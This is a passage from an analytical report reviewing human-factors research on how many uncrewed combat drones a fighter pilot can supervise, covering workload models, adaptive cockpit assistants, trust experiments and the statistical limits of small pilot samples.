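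The Army modellers later moved away from the figure. They had used thresholds of 60, 40 and 7 in different projects. Mitchell and Samms say in *Predicting the Consequences of Workload Management Strategies with Human Performance Modeling* that researchers had not agreed on a threshold and that a single value was hard to defend to engineers. One reason was that normal scores varied so much between jobs. In their example, a tank driver might reach 200 while the loader reached only 60.

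They recommended comparing each person's workload under a new design with the same person's workload under the existing one, separately for each phase of a mission. For the fighter pilot, this would mean looking at how much the drones increase workload. Peak workload rose from 47 to 61 and average workload from about 34 to 42. Both increases are large enough to justify tests with real pilots, but neither shows by itself that the pilot would be overloaded.

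### Five ways to run the fight

In the thesis, Andrews changed the model to compare five conditions. In one, the pilot had no drones. In three others, the pilot fought alongside three drones and used one delegation level throughout. In the last, the pilot used a mix of all three levels but did not personally attack anything.

| Condition | Average workload | Maximum workload | Enemy aircraft surviving, out of four | Fights in which all four were destroyed |
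|---|---|---|---|---|
| No drones | 33.83 | 46.27 | 3.779 | 0% |
| Steering orders | 43.22 | 56.57 | 2.467 | 1% |
| Directed engagements | 42.73 | 56.72 | 1.775 | 10% |
| Whole attacks delegated | 42.15 | 56.29 | 1.420 | 22% |
| Mixed orders, pilot out of the fight | 19.77 | 32.66 | 1.945 | 6% |

Delegating whole attacks instead of steering the drones reduced the number of surviving enemy aircraft by more than 40 per cent, but average workload by only 2.5 per cent. Peak workload also barely changed, with the maximum scores for the three delegation levels within half a point of each other.

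Andrews writes that workload passed the saturation threshold of 60 with steering orders, yet the maximum in the table is 56.57. The statement refers to a graph of a single simulated fight, while the table probably gives the average of the maximum scores from 30 fights. If so, the average is less reassuring than it looks, because workload peaked above 60 in some fights but not in others.

The differences in workload are small mostly because the model's input scores were similar. Giving a steering order scored 11.6 and delegating a whole attack scored 10.9. Watching a drone carry out the order scored 11.8 for steering and 10.8 for an attack. Whichever level the pilot used, giving or watching an order added about 11 points while it lasted, so the average could not change much.

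The simulated pilot also watched the drone carry out each attack order, which took about 100 seconds on average, compared with two or three seconds for a steering order. A real pilot who trusted the drone might do something else for most of that time, in which case delegation would save more work than the model predicts. A pilot who did not trust it might watch as closely as the simulated one and save very little work.

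The improvement in results also depends on how long the pilot was assumed to take to command a drone. Andrews set this at 40 seconds with steering orders, 10 seconds with a directed engagement and 5 seconds with a whole attack, because a pilot would need several steering orders to achieve what one attack order can do. This is sensible, but it means that the speed advantage was an input to the model, not a result. In a ten-minute fight, a pilot who needs 40 seconds to direct one drone has much less time for the other two.

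Andrews points out that the result also assumes the software is nearly as good as the pilot at directing a drone. If the drones often chose the wrong target or attacked from a bad position, the pilot would have to correct them and would lose much of the time saved. The overrides in the study's video suggest that this sometimes happened. The model includes overrides, but Andrews did not vary the software's quality, so the model can't show how much poorer software would worsen the results.

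The number of surviving enemy aircraft differed by a statistically significant amount between every pair of conditions. That means little here, because running a simulation enough times can make almost any difference significant. The average number of surviving drones also differed significantly between some conditions, but it only ranged from 2.857 with steering orders to 2.922 with whole attacks. The accuracy of the inputs matters more, and extra runs can't test it.

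Workload changed most in the last condition, where the average fell to 19.77, lower than for a pilot with no drones. Andrews recommends building drones that can accept all three kinds of order, partly because workload was so low in this condition. But the pilot also stopped fighting in this condition, which could have lowered the workload too.

Comparing this result with the original model separates the effect of mixing orders from the effect of not fighting. In the original model, the pilot gave a mix of orders in the same proportions as the real pilots, but was also fighting, and average workload was 42.34. Flying to a target, the main task in the pilot's fighting loop, has a score of 22.6. Subtracting that leaves 19.74, almost exactly the average in the last condition. The workload fell because the pilot stopped fighting, and there is no sign that mixing the orders helped.

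The pilot's side did modestly better when the pilot also fought. With mixed orders, an average of 1.58 enemy aircraft survived when the pilot joined in and 1.945 when the pilot stayed out. But the pilot's own attacks accounted for more than half of the workload, and they were dangerous. Pilots lost 24 per cent of their encounters with enemy aircraft, compared with 4 per cent for the drones.

These numbers are a reason to keep the pilot at a distance and let the drones fight, but the pilot can't always stay back. Enemy aircraft may get past the drones, or the drones may run out of missiles. The pilot would then have to start fighting just when the drones were in the most trouble, and workload would rise to at least the level of the other conditions.

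There is still a good argument for letting pilots mix their orders. Andrews suggests that this would give them enough control to anticipate what the drones will do, and the real pilots did use all three levels when they had the choice. But the model does not represent how well a pilot understands the drones, so it cannot test this argument.

### Why three is not a measured limit

Andrews concludes that a pilot could successfully command "up to 3" drones against four enemy aircraft with an acceptable workload. Whenever the study or the model included drones, it included three, so the result can't show that three is the most a pilot can supervise. Andrews lists how many drones a pilot can handle as a subject for future research.

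Running the same model with more drones would probably not answer it, because the scores suggest that the pilot deals with one drone task at a time. When the pilot was fighting alone, workload was usually between 32 and 34, which matches the scores for flying the aircraft and heading for a target. With three drones it was usually between 40 and 42, about 8 points higher, which is close to the 7.6 for watching a single drone attack.

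If a second drone needed help at that moment, it would have to wait, and its waiting would not raise the workload score, which sums only the pilot's current tasks. The score could therefore be the same with three drones as with ten, even as more drones went without orders. Even the score for planning what the drones should do rises only from 10.8 for one drone to 11.8 for three. Cummings and Mitchell's corrected version of fan-out does count the waiting.

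A useful model would give each drone its own stream of reports, requests and problems, as McGrogan and Schneider did for each Predator. It would also need to simulate several enemy attacks at once and mistakes by an overloaded pilot. Researchers could then add drones to the model until the results stopped improving, and check that predicted limit with pilots in a simulator.

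## Ordering tasks instead of manoeuvres, and help that adapts to the pilot

Designers hope to keep workload manageable by letting pilots order tasks instead of manoeuvres, and by having the cockpit help more when the pilot is struggling. Andrews's model could not show how much work a real pilot saves by handing over a whole task and looking elsewhere, so measuring that takes experiments with people. Much of the evidence from a fighter cockpit comes from the University of the Bundeswehr Munich, where German Air Force pilots have flown simulated missions with several drones.

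### Calling a play

In Christopher Miller and Raja Parasuraman's Playbook, an operator directs automated vehicles much as a coach calls a play that the team has already practised. The software holds a model of each task, its subtasks and the ways of doing them. An operator can call for a search of an area and leave the rest to the software, or specify which vehicle goes, what route it takes and where it must not fly. Operators can delegate more when they are busy and less when they have a particular plan in mind.

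The US Air Force Research Laboratory built ground control stations that let operators work in this way. Rowe, Spriggs and colleagues (2018), in *Fusion Framework*, describe a test station that runs IMPACT, a planner for teams of uncrewed vehicles. They argue that much military automation has disappointed more because of how it worked with people than because of what it could do. Operators rejected it when they could not see why it acted, redirect it when it reached its limits or predict its behaviour when the stakes were high. Play calling mainly helps with redirecting, so an operator who calls a play still needs another way to find out why the software carried it out as it did.

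The software also has to interpret an order as the operator meant it. *Supervisory Presentation for Research, Information, Integration and Testing (SPRINT)* (Hughes, Rothwell and colleagues, 2015) describes a tool for Vigilant Spirit, another of the laboratory's stations. An operator whose drones are escorting a convoy writes the rules of the mission in English. The tool translates them into formal logic so a program can check whether the drones' tasks and routes obey them. An operator on the ground may have time to write such rules before a mission, but a fighter pilot under attack does not.

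### One order, from touch to correction

The Munich researchers call their version task-based guidance. Their simulator has a stick and throttle, a projected outside view and three touchscreens. The touchscreens are built into the cockpit, unlike the tablets pilots have used in flight tests.

To have a drone attack a missile site, the pilot touches the site on the central map, and a ring-shaped menu opens around it. To keep the menu short, the software offers only actions that suit the type of mission. The pilot chooses an attack and can then change its details. The researchers filled in some of these details beforehand, after interviewing German fighter pilots.

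Next, the pilot decides how much of the scheduling to hand over. A timeline shows a row of tasks for each aircraft, and the pilot has four options:

- give the task to the team and let the planning software choose both the drone and the time
- choose the drone and let the software find a place for the task in its list
- choose the drone and the place in its list
- fix the exact start time

The timeline shows no slot for a drone that lacks the right sensor or weapon for the task. Once the pilot orders a task, the planning software fits it in with the existing ones. A detour delays the drone's later tasks and any tasks of other drones that depend on them. The pilot sees the effect on the timeline straight away. The drone's own software then works out the route and how to use the sensors and weapons.

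The drone's reports include pictures. In a ground attack, an aircraft with a camera has to find and identify the target, and somebody has to check afterwards whether the attack worked. In one recorded flight, the pilot studied a picture of the target before the attack and confirmed the hit about a minute after the weapon's release.

A pilot who dislikes the plan can drag a task to another place or another aircraft. In one set of trials, the software distributed 105 tasks by itself, and the pilots moved only nine of them. The software had assigned all nine to the pilot's own fighter, and the three pilots who moved them did not want to do them.

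### What the planning software saved

In those trials, four Eurofighter pilots and four Tornado pilots each flew two missions with the planning software and two in which they scheduled every task themselves. In the example mission described, the pilot had three drones, new instructions arrived in flight and missile sites appeared without warning.

For most orders, the software made little difference. Pilots were on average 0.9 seconds faster with it (p = 0.006). The researchers excluded orders that took more than 20 seconds, most of them from flights without the software, so the true saving was probably larger. However, their test treated 417 orders from eight pilots as independent, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

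The slow orders mostly involved tasks that depended on each other. The software clearly saved time on these tasks (p < 0.001), since a pilot without it had to work out all the knock-on delays. Pilots made three planning errors without the software and two with it. They needed about 180 seconds to find and fix an error without it, but about 20 seconds with it because it pointed out the conflict. Five errors are too few for a reliable comparison.

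Pilots could also give several aircraft a single team task. They did this in 81 per cent of the situations that called for teamwork, and it was on average 9.5 seconds faster than ordering each aircraft separately. For tasks that needed only one aircraft, they usually chose the exact place in the list themselves, which the researchers took as a sign that they had spare capacity. *Design, Implementation and Evaluation of a Manned-Unmanned Teaming Concept* (Schwerd and Schulte, 2020) describes a similar pattern across the Munich trials. Pilots handed over more when time was short, and used detailed control to improve plans the software had made.

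### Six missions with drones and swarms

The researchers also tested the whole system in longer missions. According to the University of the Bundeswehr Munich's *MUM-T testing in the jet simulator "Pilot-in-the-Loop"* (2019), the tests began in November 2019, with two pilots a week for four weeks. After two days of training, each pilot flew six missions from take-off to landing, two at each of three levels of difficulty. In some missions, the pilot commanded a swarm of about ten small, cheap drones as if it were a single aircraft.

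| Mission | Pilot's team | Mean NASA-TLX |
|---|---|---|
| Easy: find mobile targets among known defences | Drones | 34.3 |
| Easy: find mobile targets among known defences | One drone and a swarm | 29.5 |
| Medium: find an urgent target among partly known defences | Drones | 36.5 |
| Medium: find an urgent target among partly known defences | Drones and a swarm | 36.5 |
| Hard: suppress a belt of air defences | Drones free to attack within an assigned area | 41.8 |
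| Hard: suppress a belt of air defences | Drones and a swarm of decoys | 49.0 |

The pilots achieved the main objective in every mission, and none reported feeling overwhelmed. One pilot missed a secondary task, one strayed from the aircraft he was meant to protect, and twice a pilot flew too close to enemy fighters.

In the medium mission, the swarm more than doubled the number of aircraft under the pilot's command but left average workload unchanged. As with the delivery drones and the DARPA swarm, the number of aircraft affected workload less than the number of separate decisions. The swarm searched the target area in 45 seconds, compared with 225 seconds for a single larger drone. In the hard mission, however, pilots rated their workload highest when they had the decoy swarm, although they valued what the decoys did.

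These ratings are weak evidence of how many drones a pilot could supervise in a real fighter. The researchers gave the number of larger drones only as "single-digit", and nobody flew the missions without drones for comparison. The researchers had also made the fighter easy to fly by automating most of the radar work and adding functions to the autopilot. They expected supervising drones from this cockpit to be, in most cases, about as complex as supervising them from a ground station. By contrast, the F-18 pilots in McMullen and Grass's experiment had to hold formation by hand.

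The simulator estimated that pilots spent about 46 per cent of the mission flying and navigating, 53 per cent checking the tactical situation, 32 per cent monitoring the drones and 27 per cent planning. The shares add up to more than 100 per cent because the pilots often did several things at once, even though the aircraft largely flew itself.

### When to warn, suggest or take over

A cockpit can add help at the right moment only if it can detect what the pilot is doing and what they have forgotten. Brand and Schulte (2021), in *Workload-adaptive and task-specific support for cockpit crews*, explain how the Munich assistant estimates this in a helicopter whose crew also commands drones.

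The assistant starts with a list of everything the crew may have to do. Each task has eight scores for the demands it makes on sight, hearing, thought, hands and speech, with separate scores for spatial and verbal material where relevant. The assistant takes the tasks that are due from the mission plan and infers which ones the crew is doing from their gaze, their use of the controls and their speech. If nobody has done a task in time, the assistant treats it as neglected. It also predicts when the crew will have too much to do by running the plan forward and adding up the demands of overlapping tasks, with extra weight for those that interfere with each other.

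If the crew is already dealing with a problem, the assistant stays quiet. Otherwise it chooses between three kinds of help:

- If the crew has the capacity to solve the problem, it draws their attention to it.
- If the extra task would overload them, it makes the task simpler, for example by offering a solution they can accept with one button.
- If they cannot cope and the risk is high, it does the task for them.

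In one simulated flight, a pilot took off in a heavily loaded helicopter as enemy troops approached. The pilot had not finished the after-take-off checklist, which included switching on the helicopter's electronic defences. The assistant detected that the pilot was busy with the take-off and with finding the helicopter's position on the map, two visually demanding tasks, so it completed the checklist itself. Afterwards the pilot rated the intervention six out of seven for being supportive, but only five for how clear the type of help was.

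Brand and Schulte went through 45 interventions with the crews. The crews felt supported in 84 per cent of them and thought the kind of help appropriate in 93 per cent. They clearly understood what kind of help they were getting in only 78 per cent. Brand and Schulte also report that the assistant several times prevented the loss of the helicopter, for instance by lowering the landing gear at the last moment. But the researchers did not test the same missions without the assistant, so some of these crews might have noticed their mistakes in time on their own.

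Eight German Air Force pilots tried the three kinds of help separately in the fighter simulator. They flew three missions in which missile sites suddenly appeared. In one mission the assistant only gave a hint, in another it proposed a drone and a time for an attack, and in the third it ordered the attack itself and let the pilot cancel it. The kind of help was fixed for each mission, so the experiment did not test whether the assistant could choose well between the three kinds.

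The pilots then watched replays and rated the workload of each situation with and without the help. Hints increased workload when a missile site threatened a drone or the fighter, because the pilot had to both deal with the threat and dismiss the message. Proposals and takeovers made little or no difference, contrary to what the researchers had expected. The pilots still liked the proposals, but they found a takeover more appropriate when their own aircraft was in danger. They turned away from the missile site before giving orders, so help that needed their approval had to wait. They objected to takeovers in less critical situations.

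The researchers also programmed the assistant to make mistakes. When a missile site merely blocked the route, the rules required pilots to fly around it, but the assistant's solution was to attack it. If the assistant took over, pilots had to cancel the attack to avoid breaking the rules. They still rated these faulty takeovers more favourably than the researchers thought was warranted, perhaps because cancelling took only one touch.

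Schwerd and Schulte, in *Fighter Cockpit Adaption to Online Situation Awareness Measurement*, tried to help pilots notice changes instead of doing tasks for them. Their software records each object a pilot looks at and the values displayed at that moment, such as an enemy aircraft's speed and heading. It then compares the recorded values with the current ones. If a relevant value has changed too much, the software shows a message or marks the map. To decide what was relevant, Schwerd and Schulte interviewed eight fighter pilots about the decisions they make and the information each decision requires.

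Three fighter pilots tried the system. They liked the marks on the map but ignored the alerts as soon as they got busy. They disliked being told what they already knew and wanted alerts only when they had to act. Schwerd and Schulte found that the method produces more alerts when the pilot has the least attention for them, because a pilot who concentrates on one demanding task stops looking at other things and the software detects more gaps in awareness. Delaying the alerts until the pilot finishes the task would avoid this, but a missile warning cannot wait.

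Adaptive help looks better in an early test reported in *Adaptive Autonomy in the Air Force* (Paul, Durrmeyer and colleagues, 2026). The software offered to take over the heading and altitude of a simulated Rafale fighter, and the pilot could accept or refuse.

| Type of help | Mission performance | Missed strikes | NASA-TLX, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 33% | 14.4 |
| Simple autopilot | 81% | 13% | 13.4 |
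| Suggested takeover | 89% | 8% | 12.6 |

The suggestions seem to have improved performance more than they reduced workload. But most of the improvement came with the simple autopilot, which did not adapt to the pilot. Practice may explain some of the rest. Paul and colleagues list the sessions in the order no help, autopilot, suggestions, then the same three again. If the pilots flew them in that order, they had more practice in each round by the time they received suggestions.

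### Who decides on the handover

Designers of an assistant that can take over a task must decide whether the pilot should have to agree and how much the display should show about the assistant's reasons. Vogl, Atchley and colleagues tested both questions with 24 qualified Army aviators at the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory (*Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, 2025).

The aviators took a general multitasking test on a desktop computer, with no drones and no enemy. They did four jobs at once: putting out warning lights, following radio instructions, keeping a moving circle on a target and balancing fuel between tanks. Automation could do any of the four and was set to score 80 to 85 per cent, about as good as a novice or slightly better. It acted when an IMPRINT workload score became too high or too low. Because the test's events were scripted, the software could also predict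 workload five seconds ahead, more reliably than any real cockpit could.

Each aviator completed four ten-minute sessions. In two of them, a panel showed the workload estimate and the limits at which the automation would act, and let the aviator adjust some of the automation's decisions. The panel was hidden in the other two. Each pair included one session with voluntary handovers, in which a switch changed colour to suggest a handover and the aviator decided, and one with forced handovers, in which the automation took or returned tasks by itself.

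Vogl and colleagues measured awareness by pausing the test to ask what was happening, what it meant and what would happen next. The table gives the average scores. For understanding and prediction, a perfect score is 1.

| Display and handover | NASA-TLX | Multitasking efficiency | Understanding | Prediction | Gaze on the fuel task while automated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden, forced | 61.1 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.21 | 18% |
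| Hidden, voluntary | 61.8 | 0.64 | 0.85 | 0.36 | 12% |
| Visible, forced | 62.2 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 33% |
| Visible, voluntary | 59.9 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.54 | 14% |

Vogl and colleagues conclude that the visible panel increased workload, and they recommend hiding it by default. Their own averages do not support this. The NASA-TLX ratings were nearly the same in all four sessions, and the aviators multitasked more efficiently and monitored the warning lights better with the panel visible. An analysis combining all the workload measures did find a strong difference between the displays (p = 0.002), but the researchers may have misread its direction. Before the analysis, they reversed the performance scores so that higher numbers would mean more workload, and they may later have read the reversed numbers as if higher still meant better.

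The panel had a mixed effect on awareness. Aviators understood the situation somewhat better when the panel was hidden (p = 0.006) but made better predictions when it was visible (p < 0.001), although according to the report's summary both were better with it hidden. One prediction question was how many seconds remained until the next workload prompt, which has little in common with predicting an enemy's next turn.

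The evidence for voluntary handover is stronger. It raised understanding from 0.70 to 0.85 with the panel hidden and from 0.57 to 0.82 with it visible (p < 0.001). Part of this gain may come from the questions, because one asked which tasks had been automated, and people who made that decision themselves would be more likely to remember it. Aviators were slightly worse at reporting the current state of the displays when handover was voluntary. Voluntary handover had no clear effect on overall workload.

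Vogl and colleagues also found more trust with voluntary handover when they combined several measures (p = 0.002), while the visible panel had no significant effect. The evidence came mainly from where aviators looked. They spent less time checking the fuel task after choosing to hand it over, but their questionnaire ratings of the automation hardly changed. Less checking could reflect either well-placed trust or neglect, since some checking was sensible when the automation aimed for a score of only 80 per cent.

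A fighter pilot will not always have time to agree to a handover. The Munich pilots wanted the assistant to act by itself when a missile site threatened their own aircraft, and Vogl and colleagues accept forced takeovers in emergencies. A pilot could also give permission in advance, for instance by allowing the drones to attack any missile site within a certain area. The pilot then decides at a quiet moment, but knows less about the situation in which the drones will act.

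### Less to do, less to know

An old objection to automation is that it replaces doing a task with watching it. People are bad at watching something that usually works, and if it does something unexpected, they have to take over in a situation they have not been following. Brand and Schulte add that automation can cause workload peaks and often leaves people with the hardest thinking. A pilot might therefore have an easy flight until the drones get into trouble, and then have to understand the positions and problems of several aircraft at once.

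In an earlier version of the Munich researchers' fighter cockpit, the pilot gave three drones a goal as a team, and the drones divided the work among themselves. The pilots completed every mission, but at times they had too little to do. The researchers concluded that so much autonomy had weakened situation awareness and encouraged complacency. The pilots asked for a way to give tasks to particular drones, especially in quieter periods.

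The later cockpit was designed with this in mind. It lets pilots keep as much of the planning as they want, and the assistant is supposed to leave them alone for as long as possible. Brand and Schulte argue that this restraint keeps the crew involved. Some evidence supports their view. Pilots with the planning software often placed tasks by hand when the software could have done it, and they noticed when it gave their own jet a job they did not want. The Army aviators understood more when they decided on the handover themselves.

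But other results from the same cockpit support the objection. In the hard mission, workload was lower in the version where drones could attack any missile site within an assigned area than with the decoy swarm. After that version, 75 per cent of the pilots could not say how many missile sites there had been or of what type. The researchers gave no comparable figure for the decoy version, so the drones' autonomy may not have been the only cause. Pilots may not need to remember sites that the drones have already destroyed, but a pilot who does not know how many sites there are cannot notice that the drones have missed one.

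Schwerd and Schulte designed the alerts to improve pilots' awareness, but in a few situations pilots stopped monitoring a display because they relied on spoken messages to tell them what mattered. If the software had left something out, they would have been less likely to find it themselves.

Pilots may prefer a level of automation that reduces their situation awareness. In *Human System Integration in Future AI-Supported MUM-T Mission Management*, Thomas-Friedrich, Ernst and Friedrich (2026) showed German Air Force pilots a mock-up of a cockpit display for managing drones. The pilots wanted the drones to fly as autonomously as possible, to keep their own workload down. They wanted to set limits, such as keeping half of the drones within a certain distance of the fighter, and to change priorities, such as how much risk to accept, rather than edit individual tasks. Thomas-Friedrich and colleagues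 warn that situation awareness can suffer in systems this automated.

Researchers could test the objection directly by making a drone fail without warning and timing how long pilots take to notice at each delegation level. The Munich planning trials suggest that the delay could be long. When no software pointed out their errors, pilots took about three minutes to find and correct them, even in their own plans.

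## Four drones per pilot: the Air Force Research Laboratory studies

Researchers at the US Air Force Research Laboratory ran an experiment and a follow-up in which experienced fighter pilots supervised four CCAs from a realistic simulated cockpit, a setup unusually close to the planned job. In the first experiment, the researchers made drones misbehave to study trust, not how quickly pilots notice a fault. The two experiments help to show what affects how much attention a drone needs, in particular whether the pilot trusts it and whether another drone could take its place.

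### One faulty drone among four

Lyons, Mator and colleagues published the first experiment in 2024 as *Is the Pull-Down Effect Overstated?* The pull-down effect occurs when one machine's mistake makes the person in charge trust every machine in the group less, including those that have worked perfectly. Mator and Piper, in *The contagion effect of trust in multi-UAV systems*, trace the idea to a 2009 experiment by Keller and Rice and set out two theories. People may judge each machine on its own record (component-specific trust), or they may judge the system as a whole (system-wide trust), so that one bad machine lowers their trust in the rest.

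Losing trust in a drone adds to a pilot's workload because the pilot has to check it more often. Suppose a pilot checks each trusted drone once a minute and each distrusted drone three times a minute, and each check takes five seconds. Four trusted drones then take 20 seconds of every minute. If one fails and the pilot loses trust only in that one, the total rises to 30 seconds. If the pilot loses trust in all four, it rises to 60 seconds, which leaves no time to fly the fighter.

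Dolan (2024), in *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics*, describes a study of 13 active and retired pilots with experience of fighters such as the F-16 and F-35. Each pilot flew six scenarios with four drones. All the drones worked properly in two scenarios, and in each of the other four, one drone made an error.

Mator and Piper described the design while the experiment was still running. The faulty drone lagged behind in formation and then corrected itself. Pilots had 20 seconds to report the error before an air battle manager, who directs aircraft by radio, told them about it. At the end of each scenario, the pilot chose one of the four drones to strike an important ground target. Pilots then answered questions about the error, their trust in the drones and how mentally demanding the task had been with each drone.

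Over the six scenarios, each pilot saw 24 drone performances. Four were faulty, 12 were sound but in a group with a faulty drone, and eight were sound in a group without faults. If there were a pull-down effect, pilots would trust the drones less in the 12 than in the eight.

Lyons and colleagues found no significant effect of this kind. The pilots distinguished between the drone that had failed and the ones that had not, as the component-specific theory predicts. They also rated the faulty drones as significantly more demanding than the reliable ones. If the same holds in combat, an unreliable drone will need more of the pilot's attention, but the rest of the group will not.

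Pilots who reported more trust in a drone also reported less workload, but raising trust would not necessarily reduce workload. A drone that lags behind adds work and gives the pilot a reason to trust it less, so the fault could explain both ratings. A pilot could also save effort by trusting a drone more than its performance justifies, but would then be slower to notice its next mistake.

### Why the blame stayed on one drone

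The experiment made it fairly easy for pilots to identify which drone had made an error. If they missed the error, somebody told them about it, and the drone soon corrected itself. In combat, a pilot may know only that a target is still standing or that a report was wrong. A pilot who can't tell which drone is at fault has good reason to check all of them, even if he or she judges each one carefully.

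Distrusting several drones after one fails can also be sensible. Two drones of the same type may run the same mission autonomy software, so a programming error that made one turn the wrong way could do the same to the other. Battle damage to one drone, however, would not be a reason to distrust the other. Pilots therefore need to know which drone failed and why.

Lyons and colleagues varied the type of drone to see whether obvious differences between drones would stop distrust from spreading. In some scenarios all four drones were the same type, called either SNAKE or LION, and in others there were two of each. Lyons told Dolan he was surprised that the types made no difference to what pilots thought or did. But the types differed mainly in their names and suggested capabilities, and he acknowledged that the scenario might not have given pilots enough reason to care.

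The pilots' choice of a drone for the strike is also a limited measure of trust, because a pilot who had lost confidence in all four still had to choose one. Researchers can use the choice to infer which drone the pilot trusted most, but they can detect a fall in trust across the whole group only from the ratings.

Lyons called the work "just one study, with a pretty small sample size" and said others needed to repeat it. With 13 pilots, the study could easily have missed a moderate pull-down effect. The result is better evidence that experienced pilots can tell good drones from bad ones than that one drone's failure never affects their trust in another.

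### Identical or specialised drones

In the follow-up, the drones differed in ways that mattered to the mission. *Evaluating Pilots' Autonomous Collaborative Platform Command Decisions* (Myers, 2025) describes a mission in which pilots had to destroy three enemy ground vehicles with cannon fire and leave before enemy aircraft arrived. The pilots flew their own simulated fighter and also used a touchscreen to choose which of four drones to send against each surface-to-air missile site that threatened them along the way.

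Each pilot flew one mission with identical drones and one with specialised drones, in random order:

| | Identical drones | Specialised drones |
|---|---|---|
| Names | SNAKE-2 to SNAKE-5 | SNAKE-2, ADDER-3, VIPER-4, COBRA-5 |
| Fuel at the start | Full | Limited |
| Weapons at the start | Gun, missiles and bombs on every drone | Some had guns and missiles, others had bombs |

Each mission lasted 45 minutes according to Myers, but 60 to 90 minutes according to the researchers' preliminary results. Either length is much longer than the ten-minute fights in Andrews's model, and long enough for the pilot to use up a good part of the drones' fuel and weapons.

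The comparison between identical and specialised drones has practical value for air forces because experienced operators in a 2023 wargame preferred to mix cheap, expendable drones with more capable ones. But a mixed group gives the pilot more to remember. The pilot can usually send the nearest of four identical drones, but with four specialised ones may have to consider 12 facts before giving an order: the distance, fuel and weapons of each drone.

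The laboratory's researchers expected that pilots might choose differently when they were short of mental capacity. A pilot with time to think can weigh every relevant fact about each drone. A busy pilot may fall back on a simple rule, such as sending the nearest drone with a suitable weapon. For example, the nearest drone might carry the group's last two bombs, while another slightly farther away carries missiles that would work equally well. A pilot following the rule would send the nearest drone, and might later find a target that only a bomb could have destroyed.

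The researchers published preliminary results in 2025, when seven of a planned 16 pilots had completed the experiment. The pilots' ratings of mental demand, on a scale from 1 to 7, differed by an estimated 0.07 points between the two missions. The 95 per cent interval, from -0.09 to 0.21, includes zero, so the data do not show that either kind of drone was more demanding to supervise.

The researchers called this reassuring for air forces that want mixed groups, but they gave a reason why the missions may have felt alike. Even the identical drones differed once one had dropped its bombs and another had burned most of its fuel, so the pilot had to keep track of differences in both missions. Pilots gave their ratings at the end, when the identical and mixed groups were probably most alike.

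A pilot could also have kept the workload steady by switching to a simpler rule and making worse choices as a result. The ratings would not show this, but the simulator's records of the pilots' orders might. The specialised drones also started with less fuel, so if the researchers had found a difference, it could have come from the fuel shortage rather than the specialisation.

The preliminary analysis used only one of the six NASA-TLX scales, mental demand, so it does not show whether overall workload was the same.

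### Using the earlier pilots as a starting point

Seven pilots would normally be too few to give a precise estimate, so the researchers used Bayesian statistics to combine the new ratings with earlier ones. They first used the ratings of the 13 pilots in the 2024 experiment to work out which differences in workload were plausible, a starting point called the prior. They then updated the prior with the ratings of the seven new pilots.

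Some made-up numbers show how this works in a simplified case. Suppose that the earlier pilots' ratings point to no difference, with a standard error (the typical error in an estimate) of 0.1. The new pilots' ratings point to a difference of 0.3, with a standard error of 0.2. Each estimate gets a weight of one divided by its standard error squared, so the weights are 100 and 25:

combined difference = (100 × 0 + 25 × 0.3) / 125 = 0.06

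The combined standard error is 1/√125, or about 0.09, so the combined estimate is more precise than either original one. But it is also much closer to what the earlier pilots reported, because their data carry four-fifths of the weight.

The earlier data probably carried a lot of weight in the real analysis too. If the gap between a pilot's two ratings typically varied by about one point between pilots, seven pilots alone would give a 95 per cent interval of about 0.7 points on either side of the estimate. The published interval is only about 0.15 points on either side, which would be surprising unless most of the precision came from the prior.

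Borrowing data in this way makes sense when two experiments are alike. The researchers pointed out that both used the same simulator and similar pilots. But the drones in the first experiment differed mainly in name, while those in the second differed in fuel and weapons. The first group of pilots also rated the demand of working with particular drones, while the second rated a whole mission. If specialised drones do create more work, the earlier data could have pulled the estimate towards zero. Results for the new pilots alone, or with a weaker prior, would show how much the earlier data affected the estimate.

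A data entry error in the questionnaire also meant that the new pilots rated their workload from 1 to 5, while the earlier pilots had used a scale from 1 to 7. The researchers rescaled the new ratings to match. If they stretched the scale evenly, each step became 1.5 points, so a 3 became a 4 and a 5 became a 7.

This correction makes the two sets of ratings comparable, but it cannot recover distinctions that pilots would have made on the longer scale. The mistake affected both missions equally, so it is unlikely to have created a difference between them, but it could have hidden a small one. There was also little data. If one pilot had changed one rating by one step, the average for that mission would have changed by 0.21 points, three times the estimated difference between the missions.

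### The shortage of fighter pilots

Small samples are a problem in this field because there are few fighter pilots and their squadrons need them. Researchers can get more data from each pilot by simplifying the task and having the pilot repeat it many times. But a simplified task may leave out the time pressure and competing demands that cause saturation, and pilots may get better at it in ways that would not help in a real mission. With a realistic task, researchers may get only one or two long missions from each pilot.

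In a simple comparison of two missions per pilot, researchers with seven pilots would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of about 1.3 standard deviations, which is very large. With the planned 16, they would have the same chance of detecting a difference of about 0.75, and they would need 34 to detect one of 0.5. Even with all 16 pilots, the experiment could therefore miss a moderate increase in workload. A good prior would improve the odds of detecting one, though a misleading prior could reduce them.

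A small sample may also leave out the pilots who struggle most. In McMullen and Grass's formation-flying experiment, three of 33 pilots fell far behind the leader while supervising drones. If one pilot in 11 has this much difficulty, a random group of seven has about an even chance of including no such pilot, and a group of 16 has a 22 per cent chance.

The follow-up may yet produce better evidence than the ratings. Myers says the researchers recorded the pilots' commands, simulation data and EEG readings of the pilots' brain activity. Researchers could use these recordings to check whether pilots worked harder or chose worse drones as a group of identical drones became mixed. In late 2025, the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Fight's On!* (2025) still described the lab's research on how drones' properties affect pilots' decisions as under way.

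Every mission had four drones, just as every trial behind Andrews's model had three, so more pilots and EEG data would not reveal how many drones a pilot can supervise. The researchers would need missions without drones to separate the work of supervising them from the work of flying and avoiding missiles. They would also need missions with other numbers of drones, such as two or eight, to tell whether four is comfortable, close to the limit or already past it.

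The laboratory may soon be able to make some of these comparisons. It said its most immediate goal for its connected F-22 and F-16 simulators was to add CCAs that pilots could control while flying. It already uses the simulators for training research, in which pilots fly about six mission periods a day for two to four days. Three F-22 pilots and six F-16 pilots took part during one week in February 2025. Pilots answer questions about workload and stress after each set of missions, and the researchers plan to analyse radio traffic as a more objective sign of strain.

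The main purpose is to find out what training the pilots need, but the existing missions without drones could provide the missing baseline. For a fair comparison, the same pilots would have to fly similar missions with and without drones, in random order.

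## Checking what the drones report

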